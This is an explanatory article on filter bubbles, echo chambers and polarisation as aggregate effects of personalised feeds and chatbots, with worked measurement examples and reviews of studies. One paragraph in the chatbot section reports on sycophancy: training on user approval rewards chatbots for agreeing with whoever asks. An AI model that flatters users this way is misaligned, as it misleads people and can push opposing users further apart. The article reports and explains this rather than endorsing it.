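# Filter bubbles, polarisation and other aggregate social effects of personalised AI systems

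## How feeds and chatbots adapt to each user

Personalisation means adapting a system's output to recorded or inferred information about each user. A recommender system, the software behind the feeds of TikTok, Facebook and X, selects and orders posts or videos for each person. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini writes different answers for different people. Since the 1990s critics have worried about the effects of personalisation on society as well as on individuals, because it may narrow what people encounter or drive political camps apart. A newer and nearly opposite worry about chatbots is that millions of people consulting the same few systems will drift towards the same views. These are aggregate effects, meaning changes across a whole population that cannot be seen in any single post or answer. The evidence for them is mixed, and most of the effects that researchers have measured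 so far are small. Much of the argument depends on details of how the systems work.

### Inside a feed

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because the company publishes code for its "For You" feed. The software first narrows the platform's posts to a manageable pool of candidates. Some come from accounts the user follows, and a machine-learning search finds others from accounts the user doesn't follow (X, 2026). Filters then remove posts such as duplicates and those from blocked accounts.

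A model based on Grok, xAI's language model, then uses the user's past interactions to estimate how likely they are to like, reply to, repost or click on each candidate post. According to PaperAgent's *How X’s Open‑Source “For You” Recommendation Engine Works*, a post's final score is a weighted combination of these probabilities. The feed shows the highest-scoring posts first.

The weights strongly affect how posts are ranked. *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a newsletter post, lists two from X's older system: about −369 for a report to the moderators, and +75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. Suppose the model predicts a 2% chance that post A will draw such a reply and a 0.1% chance that it will be reported (these probabilities are invented). The two terms add up to 0.02 × 75 − 0.001 × 369, or about 1.13. Post B is more inflammatory, with a 4% chance of such a reply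 and a 0.5% chance of a report, so its total is 0.04 × 75 − 0.005 × 369, or about 1.16. B therefore ranks above A, even though users are five times as likely to report it.

X says it has since removed its hand-written rules about which features of a post matter and now lets the model decide. As Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* points out, any preference for a type of content is now in the trained model, so reading the published code will not reveal it.

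In the last step, the system learns from what the user does with the posts, adding it to the record used for the next round of predictions. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) traced this in a large experiment on a short-video platform whose managers wanted to encourage users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest, but only for a randomly selected set of users. During the campaign week, those users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%, compared with users who had no boost. Part of the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

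Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been giving some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. It seldom served such videos, so it collected little evidence of demand for them. The campaign produced that evidence, and later recommendations included more celebrity material. Random assignment provides strong evidence that the campaign caused the extra viewing. The evidence for the explanation is weaker, because it comes from logs of what the feed served afterwards, and habit could account for some of the persistence.

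Designers build such a feed to increase engagement, meaning measured user activity such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026) describes X's scoring as a way to raise positive actions such as likes and reduce negative ones such as blocks. The score includes no term for the range of political views shown or for how the user's own views change over time.

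### Inside a chatbot

A chatbot generates text in response to text, rather than ranking a pool of posts. Any information about the user in its input can therefore change its output.

The simplest way a chatbot adapts to a user is through the wording of the question. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours discussing his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. Johnson explained that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. ChatGPT could then use those criteria to compare Senate candidates without needing any special feature.

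Custom instructions make the same thing permanent. The user writes a few lines in the settings, about themselves or about how the chatbot should behave, and the software adds them to every conversation. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the product should start from a middle position and let users push it a long way, so that someone who asks for a conservative chatbot gets one.

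Chatbot memory carries information from earlier conversations into later ones. The underlying model can stay the same for everybody, while the software stores notes or summaries about each user and adds relevant ones to the text the model processes before answering. According to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project, a research group at Princeton University, ChatGPT builds these summaries even when the user has not asked it to remember anything. Even with memory switched off, the model's input can still include the user's full name, rough location and data about how they use the service.

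People have less control over these notes than the settings page suggests. CJR describes a study of 2,050 memory entries from eighty ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of them without being asked. The entries covered goals, intentions and beliefs as well as facts, and 28% contained information that European privacy law classes as sensitive. They came from GPT-4o, now an old model, so the exact proportions may have changed.

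Unlike personalisation for an individual, training on user approval happens before that person uses the chatbot, and everyone gets the same model. Developers collect people's judgements of which answers are better and train the model to produce more of what they prefer. But if people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the training rewards agreement with whoever is asking, and the same model can encourage a Democrat and a Republican in opposite directions. Unwarranted agreement is called sycophancy, and CJR cites a paper in *Science* in which participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use those models again.

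A chatbot's objective is harder to identify than a feed's. Developers train chatbots partly for approval, but also for accuracy and compliance with their own rules. OpenAI told NPR that it monitors its models for bias to keep ChatGPT politically neutral. However, chatbots are beginning to earn money from advertising, as feeds do. OpenAI's advertising pilot passed $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks, according to CJR, which gives the company a reason to care how often people return.

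### From the "Daily Me" to the filter bubble

Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, promoted the idea of a virtual newspaper that fits one reader's tastes, and popularised the phrase "Daily Me" for it in *Being Digital* (1995). The Lab already had a working experiment of this kind, called Fishwrap. Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, criticised the idea in *Republic.com* (2001), arguing that citizens who order only the news they like lose the chance encounters and common experiences that a democracy needs.

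Both books concern choices that readers make themselves. The internet activist Eli Pariser shifted attention to choices that software makes without the reader noticing. His book *The Filter Bubble* (2011) named the narrowed range of information that a user meets when an algorithm personalises the selection. In the best-known illustration, Pariser asked friends to search Google for "Egypt" during that year's revolution. One friend's first page of results displayed links about the uprising prominently, while another's had none. In June 2011 the journalist Jacob Weisberg ran a similar test for *Slate* with five people of differing politics, and found only minor differences that did not seem to follow ideology. Neither test could settle much, because they involved only a handful of acquaintances and a few search terms.

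Chatbots revived the worry about filter bubbles because they fit Pariser's description better than the search engines of 2011 did. A chatbot's memory can hold a detailed profile of the user, including political beliefs. A search page lists competing links, but a chatbot gives one composed answer, which makes the selection hard to see. Rafael Batista, a researcher on the social effects of AI, told NPR that a chatbot might pick out material that reinforces the way a voter already leans, so that "you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." In interviews that CJR mentions, all twenty participants preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, partly because they thought it less biased. Twenty people are too few to represent the public, but their trust would be a concern if the answers do vary with the reader.

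### How many people use them for politics

In February 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). That was up from 33% in August 2024, on a slightly different question. In the 2026 survey, 24% used a chatbot daily and 42% used chatbots to search for information.

Getting news is a less common use of chatbots, and estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked. When Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users whether they ever used the tools to get news, 13% of all adults said yes. Six months later, another Pew report, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), used a scale from "often" to "never". It found that 15% got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, and another 20% did so rarely, for a total of 35%. Growth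 over six months can hardly explain the difference between 13% and 35%. Offering "rarely" as an answer probably adds people who would say no to a yes-or-no question.

Estimates of how many US adults use chatbots for election information range from 8% to 40%. The low figure comes from *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October that asked specifically about the 2026 elections. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites the high figure from a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. Broader questions produce higher estimates. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults, about 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so as many as 44% sometimes do.

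*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news article on the October survey, reports that 76% of these users had looked for candidates' positions and 40% had sought suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That 40% amounts to roughly 3% of all adults.

Many more people encounter AI-written information without using a chatbot. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes. TikTok's feed alone probably still brings news to more Americans than all chatbots combined. Matsa (2026) reports in *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* that one in five US adults regularly gets news there, and that the share among those under 30 rose from 9% in 2020 to 39%.

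### How to read an experiment

Comparing users with non-users is a poor way to measure how any of these systems affects people. In Pew's October survey, 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults. Any difference in opinion between users and non-users might therefore be due to age.

A randomised experiment avoids this problem. Researchers randomly assign people either to receive a treatment (the treatment group) or to go without it (the control group). With enough people, random assignment spreads age, party and temperament about evenly across the two groups, so a difference too large to be explained by chance is evidence that the treatment caused it. This is why Luo and colleagues could attribute the extra late-night viewing to the sleep reminders rather than to something like a school holiday, which would have kept the control group up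 as well.

Suppose 10,000 people take part in an experiment. For a month, half get a personalised feed and half get posts from the same sources in chronological order. Everyone then rates the opposing political party from 0 to 100. The average rating is 30 in the chronological group and 28 in the personalised group, so the effect of personalisation is a drop of 2 points.

Whether 2 points is a large effect depends on how much people's ratings vary anyway. Researchers usually measure this variation with the standard deviation (SD), the typical distance of individual scores from the average. If the SD is 20 points, the effect is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1 SD, half the size that a common rule of thumb counts as small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the personalised group would give a lower rating than a random member of the control group about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if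 there were no effect. Dividing by the SD also lets researchers compare results from different scales. For example, the Algorithms+Elections Project reports a difference of 0.12 SD in the political slant of ChatGPT's answers, or roughly 0.1 points on its seven-point scale.

Detecting a small effect takes a large experiment. With 10,000 participants, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.8 points, so a 2-point drop is clearly distinguishable from zero. With 1,000, the margin is about 2.5 points, and the same drop could easily be due to chance. A small study that finds nothing may therefore have missed a real effect of this size. The average also doesn't show how the change was distributed. A 2-point drop could mean that everyone cooled slightly towards the other party, or that nine people in ten did not change and the tenth fell by 20 points.

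## Filter bubbles and echo chambers

Pariser used "filter bubble" to describe several worries. *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (Albert, Leysen and colleagues, 2026) quotes passages from his book about software that repeats people's own ideas back to them, the loss of chance encounters, and gossip and sex getting through the filter more easily than other news. Anyone testing whether filter bubbles exist first has to choose a narrower meaning.

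### What the terms mean

In the strict sense, a filter bubble exists only when personalisation narrows the range of information a person sees. A town whose only newspaper supports one party gets a narrow range of news, but this isn't a filter bubble because the news isn't personalised. A feed that adapts to each user but still shows them a wide range of material isn't one either.

An echo chamber is a social setting in which people mostly hear their own views repeated and outside voices are absent or distrusted. It needs members who repeat things to one another, but it doesn't need software, so a political club can be one. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 144 articles, classed the filter bubble as an outcome for an individual and the echo chamber as an outcome for a group.

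People can also narrow their own information without an algorithm. Selective exposure means choosing agreeable sources, as when a conservative subscribes only to conservative magazines. Homophily means befriending people like oneself, and it need not have a political motive. People make friends at work or at church, and those friends often vote the same way.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen drew a further distinction in "Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles" (2020). An epistemic bubble is a social network that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. In an echo chamber, as Nguyen uses the term, members have learned to distrust outsiders. An opposing argument may change someone's mind in an epistemic bubble, because people there haven't heard it before. Members of an echo chamber have already heard that outsiders lie, so they can take the argument as confirmation of that. A filter bubble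 can lead to an epistemic bubble, and showing people what they have missed might get them out of it, but would do little for people in an echo chamber. Many researchers use "echo chamber" more loosely, for any like-minded group that rarely hears from outsiders.

### Hard cases

A user who asks for one-sided news, perhaps by telling a chatbot to answer as a conservative would, is engaging in selective exposure, because the user chose the narrow range. Albert and colleagues cite a distinction by the legal scholar Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius and co-authors between personalisation that users select for themselves and personalisation that an algorithm selects in advance. The two can mix, as when someone asks for conservative commentary on taxes and the software, without being asked, starts supplying conservative commentary on vaccines as well. To separate them, it helps to compare the results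 with what the same requests would produce from a system that had no other information about the user.

A feed can also be narrow in topic but politically mixed. Someone might see almost nothing but immigration stories, half from the left and half from the right. If personalisation caused this, it is a filter bubble by topic, though not by political viewpoint. *PersonaAct* (2026) describes a test of topic narrowing with simulated users on the Chinese video platforms Bilibili, Douyin and Kuaishou. The researchers counted the different categories in every run of 50 videos. After 800 interactions, the count had fallen by 20% for one simulated user and by 40% for another. These drops are large, but they come from two simulated users, and category counts don't measure exposure to opposing political views.

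The last case is a person who sees plenty of opposing posts, but only as objects of ridicule. By any measure of exposure, this person is not in a filter bubble. Axel Bruns, a media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, argues in *Hyperconnectivity, Not Isolation* that such people are common among committed partisans. The New York Times is one of the main sites that the far-right outlet Breitbart links to, and in 2009 visitors to the white-supremacist site Stormfront were more likely than Yahoo News visitors to read the Times. Bruns understands echo chambers to require isolation, and so takes this as evidence against them. But the pattern seems to fit Nguyen's definition of an echo chamber well, so part of the disagreement over whether echo chambers exist is about what the term means.

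### Measuring a bubble

Imagine that Ana, who leans left, and Ben, who leans right, both search for "immigration policy" and each get ten links. Six links appear on both lists. There are 10 + 10 − 6 = 14 different links in all, so the overlap is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43. (This measure, the Jaccard index, is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common.)

Overlap shows only that the lists differ. To find out how they differ, the researcher classifies the sources by political leaning. If Ana's list has five left-leaning links, three neutral ones and two right-leaning ones, the share of opposing sources is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026), a survey of such measures, calls this share the cross-cutting ratio.

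Whether 20% is low depends on what Ana would see without personalisation. If a fresh browser with no history gets three right-leaning links out of ten, personalisation has removed one of them from Ana's results. If the fresh browser also gets two, personalisation has removed none, and the shortage comes from the search engine's general ranking or from what publishers have written. The researcher should also compare two fresh browsers, because search results can vary from minute to minute for reasons unrelated to the user.

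The two measures can give completely different results. Ana and Ben might receive the same ten left-leaning articles, so that their overlap is perfect but Ana's opposing share is zero. They might also receive articles with the same political balance but have no links in common.

A finer measure uses the whole spread of viewpoints. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues' experiment on news recommendations, *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2024), used article ratings from −2 (extreme liberal) to +2 (extreme conservative). Its diversity score is −Σ p log p ÷ log 5, where p is the share of the list with each of the five ratings. The score is 1 if the list is spread evenly over the five ratings and 0 if every article has the same rating. The experiment also measured extremeness, the average distance of the ratings from zero. A list that is half −2 and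 half +2 has an extremeness of 2 and a diversity of 0.43. A list of only centrist articles scores 0 on both. A feed can therefore become more moderate and less diverse at the same time, and whether that counts as escaping a bubble depends on which measure is used.

### Why the studies disagree

*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), a paper on recommender design, remarks in passing that Pariser's thesis "has held up well empirically". Bruns writes that evidence for filter bubbles and echo chambers is "sorely lacking". Both cite published research.

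Albert and colleagues searched four databases for empirical work on filter bubbles, narrowed 626 papers to 116 relevant ones, and analysed 40 of these in detail. They found that researchers had tested for filter bubbles in three ways. Some examined the recommendations themselves, for instance by comparing the range of topics and political views that two news websites recommended. Others examined how users responded to the recommendations, such as whether their clicks became less varied. A third group looked for changes in what users want or believe, often in simulations that ran for many rounds.

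These are different findings, and one doesn't imply the next. A feed may offer a wide range that the user ignores. A user's reading may narrow while their opinions stay the same. The review can't show how common each approach is, because Albert and colleagues chose papers for variety and stopped when new ones added no new ideas. They noticed that researchers nearly always treated the algorithm as the main cause and paid much less attention to the interface, the supply of material or the people who run the platform. Researchers are still adding measures. Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu (2026), in *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions*, present a psychological questionnaire for "filter bubble effects".

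### What people are shown

Search engines were Pariser's original example. In 2026 the University of Twente announced the results of a study in which nearly 400 people in the Netherlands collected search results through a browser extension for three months. SIDN's *How search engines and search behaviour influence online polarisation* reports that the extension ran the researchers' own queries, often clusters of words on a theme such as migration, in the participants' browsers. Because every browser ran the same queries, differences in the results could not come from the wording.

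The results differed between users, between search engines and from one moment to the next. But the differences kept shifting, and the Twente researchers concluded that search engines do not put people in stable bubbles. SIDN reported early findings that the top results were often the same for everyone, that results further down varied more, and that older and more affluent users often got different results from younger and less affluent ones. Since most people look only at the first few links, the variation lower down may matter little.

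The university's announcement gives no figure for how much the lists differed. At the time of SIDN's report, the team had not yet analysed the content of the search results, so two different lists could have been politically equivalent. The participants were volunteers, and according to the University of Twente's *The Influence of Search Engines on Polarization in Our Society*, they could take part only on a computer, not on a phone.

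*From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) studied YouTube's recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign. From 17 January to 10 April, automated browsers opened YouTube's French "National News" section more than 12,000 times, always with no viewing history. On each visit, the browser picked a video at random, watched it for about five minutes and let autoplay choose the next four. The researchers recorded 1.31 million recommended videos.

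Between the first and fifth steps of the sessions, recommendations of established news outlets (television, radio, press and online) fell by 28.6% in total. Recommendations of videos by YouTube creators and politicians rose from about 51,000 to 65,000, though television channels still had more at the end, with about 74,000. Among politicians whose party the researchers could identify, those of the far left and far right received the overwhelming majority of recommendations, and those of the centre and the moderate parties barely appeared.

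This striking imbalance isn't a filter bubble. The browsers had no history, so YouTube had almost nothing to personalise with, and the imbalance was there from the first step. Watching a far-left or far-right video made similar recommendations more likely, but this sustained the imbalance without increasing it much. The audit also doesn't show that YouTube favours extreme videos over equally available moderate ones. Figeac and colleagues did not measure what was available, and if far-left politicians such as Jean-Luc Mélenchon uploaded far more video than their centrist rivals, even a neutral system would recommend them more often. The audit does show that a feed can be lopsided for everybody, which researchers would miss if they looked only for differences between users.

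*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 37,561 readers of The Washington Post. All of them could search the newspaper's archive, and the treatment group also got AI-written answers, with links to articles, above the ordinary results. The answers increased the overlap between the topics that different readers saw, and shifted attention towards less popular topics. Both effects can occur together because an answer that draws on several articles can mention a story everyone is following alongside one that few would have opened. Most of the increase in shared information came from the answers themselves, which Lee counted as consumed when the site displayed them, whether or not anyone read them. The experiment measured only topics within one newspaper's archive, so it does not show whether chatbots that remember their users' politics narrow the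 viewpoints those users see.

Studies of people's ordinary browsing also tend to find that algorithms widen news diets. Researchers from Oxford and Liverpool tracked around 3,000 people's visits to 21 British news sites for a month, according to The Next Web's *Study: Social media contributes to a more diverse news diet* (2021). People who used search engines, social media and news aggregators had more varied news diets than those who went straight to news sites. But their diets also featured partisan outlets more prominently, according to the abstract of the study, *More diverse, more politically varied*. These comparisons are between different groups of people, and those who use many routes to the news may simply be more interested in it.

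Kiddle, Kroon and colleagues (2026), in *Do news access pathways moderate filter bubbles?*, avoided that problem by comparing people with themselves, using about a year of browsing histories from 179 Dutch users. The same person read a wider range of outlets and topics when arriving through search or social media than when going directly to a site. Part of the gain in outlets wore off with sustained use, which is the sort of gradual narrowing that Pariser's theory predicts, but the range of topics did not decline in this way.

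### User choice or the algorithm

If people do see a narrow range of views, they may have chosen it. In 2015 Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic, then researchers at Facebook, compared how much opposing news the site's ranking removed with how much users themselves avoided. *Ideological discrepancy between Facebook pages and shared news* (2026) reports that they found individual choices limited exposure to opposing news more than the ranking did. Scientific American's *How You Search the Internet Can Reinforce Your Beliefs* describes research showing that people also word their search queries in ways that tend to confirm what they already think. The Twente study could not detect this because its researchers supplied the queries.

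Some platforms also seem to personalise political content only after a strong signal from the user. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), test accounts passively watched videos from one political side, but this alone did not produce meaningful political personalisation.

The two causes are hard to separate because a feed that works well will give people more of what they like. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) makes this point about studies that treat any fall in variety as proof of a bubble. In its simulation, variety fell under two recommendation algorithms, and changing the simulated users' behaviour sometimes made more difference than changing the algorithm. The same objection applies to the falls of 20% and 40% on the Chinese video platforms.

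In late 2021, Liu and colleagues ran an experiment on user control with 102 American voters, who each rated 30 political articles in about an hour. Half could only vote articles up or down. The other half could also adjust sliders that showed what the system had inferred about their interests and politics on 11 topics.

Diversity fell by almost the same amount in both groups, 0.16 without the sliders and 0.17 with them, on the scale from 0 to 1. The sliders did not lead people to ask for a broader mix, but they did seem to help people get the degree of partisanship they wanted. Among users whose recommendations started out moderately or very extreme, those with sliders reduced extremeness by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 2, while those without hardly changed it. Users with sliders who began with mild recommendations ended up with slightly more extreme ones. Each of these comparisons involved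 only about 17 people per group, and none of the differences between the groups met the paper's stricter threshold for running several tests at once.

In the questionnaire at the end, people without sliders mostly agreed that they had seen a diverse range of political views. Agreement dropped substantially after Liu and colleagues showed them a chart of the articles they had actually received. People's impressions are evidently a poor guide to whether they are in a bubble, which is a reason to be wary of surveys that rely on them.

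Removing personalised ranking may not prevent echo chambers either. *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot* (Tangermann, 2025) describes a simulation in which Petter Törnberg and Maik Larooij at the University of Amsterdam filled a social network with users powered by GPT-4o. They tried six remedies for echo chambers, including a chronological feed, and none worked well. Bots may not behave like people, but the result fits the view that people can sort themselves into like-minded groups through whom they follow and what they repost, even when a ranking algorithm has little influence.

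### Do many people live in bubbles?

Bruns thinks very few people live in filter bubbles. He argues that a bubble would have to be almost complete to cut people off from reality in the way Sunstein and Pariser feared, and that seeing a little more content they agree with and a little less they disagree with would not be enough. Sealing oneself off is hard even for those who try. Before the 2016 US election, many Facebook and Twitter users told Pew that they had tried to get rid of contacts who supported the other candidate, but that the unwanted politics kept appearing. Most people care too little about politics to try. Their online contacts include relatives, colleagues and people who share a hobby, and some of these will disagree with them. Politics is also a limited part of what they see. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) estimates that it made up about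 18% of the material users could have come across on the site.

People may encounter a more even political mix online than offline. In *Offline partisan segregation exceeds online echo chambers in the United States*, Brown, Ventura and colleagues matched about 950,000 Twitter users to voter records and compared the politics of the accounts each user followed with the party of the voters living nearest to them. Users mostly followed like-minded accounts, but their neighbourhoods were even more one-sided. The comparison is imperfect because people can live next door to someone for years without hearing their opinions, whereas they see posts from the accounts they follow every day. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that people had a balanced set of contacts before social media.

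The usual reply is that averages can hide small groups. If 950 of 1,000 users see 30% opposing content and the other 50 see 2%, the average is 28.6%. That looks healthy, and a study that reported only the average would miss the 50. Yet 5% of American adults would be about 13 million people. Kiddle and colleagues found a version of this problem in their Dutch data, where overall associations between variety and the routes people took to the news could mask opposing patterns.

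*Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) found some direct evidence of echo chambers among Reddit users who kept discussing Brexit over a long period. Nearly 40% of their interactions were with like-minded users, exchanges with the other side were rare, and their views changed little. These users were unusually committed, so the results can't be extended to ordinary Reddit users. The study also doesn't show that Reddit's software caused the pattern.

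Bruns answers that the most committed partisans are also the people most likely to know what the other side says, because they seek it out to attack it. If that is right, researchers who count opposing posts will keep finding that bubbles are rare, and will classify some of the most hostile people as seeing a balanced mix of views. They would also need to know how people respond to the opposing posts they see.

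## What polarisation means and how it is measured

Writers use the word "polarisation" for several different things. For example, someone who reads an opposing post may move further away from the view it expresses, or may keep the same opinion but come to dislike the people on the other side. In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) distinguish nine meanings for opinions on a single issue, and point out that for any two of them, one can rise while the other stays the same or falls. Four changes matter most in arguments about feeds and chatbots: opinions spread out, they cluster in two camps, they line up with party, or the two sides grow to dislike each other.

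### Spread, clustering and sorting

If ten people rate, from 0 to 10, how far the government should raise taxes to pay for public services, and they answer 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the mean is 5. A crude measure of spread is the distance between the lowest and highest answers, which is 8, but the other eight answers do not affect it. A better measure is the average distance from the mean. The distances are 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the spread is 2.

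If the five people with the lowest answers all move to 3 and the other five all move to 7, everyone is 2 points from the mean, so the spread is still 2. But four people used to give answers from 4 to 6, and now nobody does. This is clustering, and one way to measure it is to count the people left in the middle. A low count doesn't always mean people are divided, because if all ten moved to 9, the middle would be just as empty and everyone would agree. For this reason, as Bramson and colleagues explain, the political scientist Morris Fiorina and co-authors see polarisation only when people leave the middle for both sides.

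If the two camps then move out to 1 and 9, the spread doubles to 4, while the number of people in the middle stays at zero.

Partisan sorting means that people's views on issues line up with their party. If, among the original ten people, those at 1, 3, 5, 5, 7 and 9 support the Orange party and those at 2, 4, 6 and 8 support the Purple party, each party's supporters average 5 and the gap between the parties is zero. If the Orange supporters at 7 and 9 then switch to Purple, and the Purple supporters at 2 and 4 switch to Orange, the Orange average falls to 3.3 and the Purple average rises to 7.5. The gap is now 4.2, although nobody has changed their mind about taxes.

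| What happens to the ten people | Spread (average distance from the mean) | People in the middle (4 to 6) | Gap between party averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Two camps form at 3 and 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The camps move to 1 and 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Four of the original ten switch party | 2 | 4 | 4.2 |
| All of the original ten move up one point | 2 | 4 | 0 |

When there are several issues, even a measure of clustering can miss how divided people are. People might split into two camps on taxes and two on immigration, but if the camps have different members, most people will agree about immigration with some of those they oppose on taxes. A society in which the same two groups disagree mildly about everything may be more divided than one with fierce but unrelated disagreements.

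Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, tried to measure that kind of division without confusing it with sorting. They took answers to 14 policy questions from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, and used an algorithm to group respondents into two clusters by how similar their answers were, without using their party. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between the clusters grew from 0.22 in 1988 to 0.36 in 2024. The sustained rise came between 2008 and 2020, followed by a slight fall.

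Sorting increased as well, because members of each cluster became more likely to identify with the expected party. The content of the clusters also changed. In 1988, people with generally right-leaning opinions were not noticeably stricter about abortion than people with left-leaning ones, but by 2024 they were. The method always produces two clusters, even from a population with no natural divide, so it shows that the two halves of the American public have moved apart, but not that there is an empty space between them.

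### When everyone moves the same way

The last row of the table shows a shift in opinion rather than polarisation. All ten people want taxes one point higher than before, but they are as far apart as they were. A chatbot that moved every user's opinion by the same amount could change an election result without polarising anyone. If it moved everyone to the same opinion, the spread would fall to zero, and the worry would be a loss of variety in opinion.

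Two groups can also drift apart while moving in the same direction, if one moves faster. Young and colleagues found this on seven of their 14 issues. On most of the seven, both clusters moved left and the left-leaning cluster moved further. On the other seven issues, the clusters moved in opposite directions, which is the only pattern they call "true" polarisation. The distance between the clusters grew in both cases, so a researcher also needs to know where each cluster started to tell the two patterns apart.

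### The feeling thermometer

Affective polarisation is dislike of the other political side, which none of these measures captures. American researchers usually measure it with the ANES "feeling thermometer", on which respondents rate each party from 0 to 100 degrees. A rating above 50 means they feel favourable and warm towards the party, a rating below 50 means they don't, and 50 is neutral. A person's score is their rating of their own party minus their rating of the other.

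Suppose the six original Orange supporters each give their own party 70 and the Purple party 30, a gap of 40. The four Purple supporters each give their own party 60 and the Orange party 45, a gap of 15. The group's affective polarisation score is (6 × 40 + 4 × 15) ÷ 10, or 30. If a bitter campaign then leads everyone to rate the other party 20 degrees lower, the score rises to 50, even if nobody's views on taxes have changed.

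With more than two parties, researchers have to decide which rivals to count and how much weight to give each. Suppose someone rates their own party 80, a large rival 50 and a small rival 10. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, weight each rival by its number of supporters. If the large rival has three times as many supporters as the small one, this person's score is 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 70, or 40. In a study described in the University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?*, researchers used only the party each person liked least, which would give this person a score of 70. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same formula.

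### The American trend as a yardstick

Boxell and colleagues calculate that the average gap in the United States rose from 27.4 degrees in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. A straight line fitted through all the survey years rises by 0.56 degrees a year. *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization* (Tyler and Iyengar, 2023) reports a similar rise, from 24 degrees in 1980 to 51 in 2020.

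Nearly all of the change comes from colder ratings of the other party, since people's ratings of their own party have been fairly stable. The share of partisans who gave the other party a zero rose from 8% in 2000 to 40% in 2020, according to Tyler and Iyengar.

Some of the increase is due to a change in how the ANES collects answers. It used to rely on interviewers, but many respondents now fill in the survey themselves, and people give harsher ratings when no interviewer is present. Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) puts the difference at roughly 6 to 8 degrees. In the interviews alone, the average rating of the other party still fell from 48 in 1978 to 26 in 2024, or about 0.5 degrees a year. Tyler and Iyengar also tested whether the ANES attracts unusually partisan people, or whether its many political questions make respondents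 feel more partisan before they reach the thermometer question. Neither explained much of the rise.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, compare the results of their feed experiment with the American trend, which they round to 0.6 degrees a year. A 2-degree effect equals a little over three years of that trend. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, make the same kind of conversion. These conversions compare only the size of the changes. If people feel 2 degrees warmer for a week and then go back to normal, the effect has not reversed three years of growing dislike.

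The yardstick also applies only to the United States. Of the 12 countries that Boxell and colleagues studied, six became less polarised over the four decades, including Germany, where the gap shrank by 3.7 degrees per decade. Online news spread in all 12 countries, so it is hard to blame the internet alone. Its growth also had a weak or negative association with the growth of affective polarisation. But after 2000, the trend in polarisation was upward in every country except Britain and Germany.

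### Whether the thermometer measures hatred

A rating of 26 degrees is low, but the survey question doesn't mention hatred. Fiorina (2024), in *What About Affective Polarization?*, argues that many researchers read far too much into the numbers. Survey answers have no consequences for the people who give them, so people may use them to show support for their party. In a survey of eight north-eastern states, the political scientist Eitan Hersh asked whether parents would be upset if their child married a supporter of the other party. 32% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans said yes. When he asked baseball fans about a child marrying a fan of a rival team, 17% to 20% said yes, so being upset by such a marriage doesn't necessarily indicate a serious social division.

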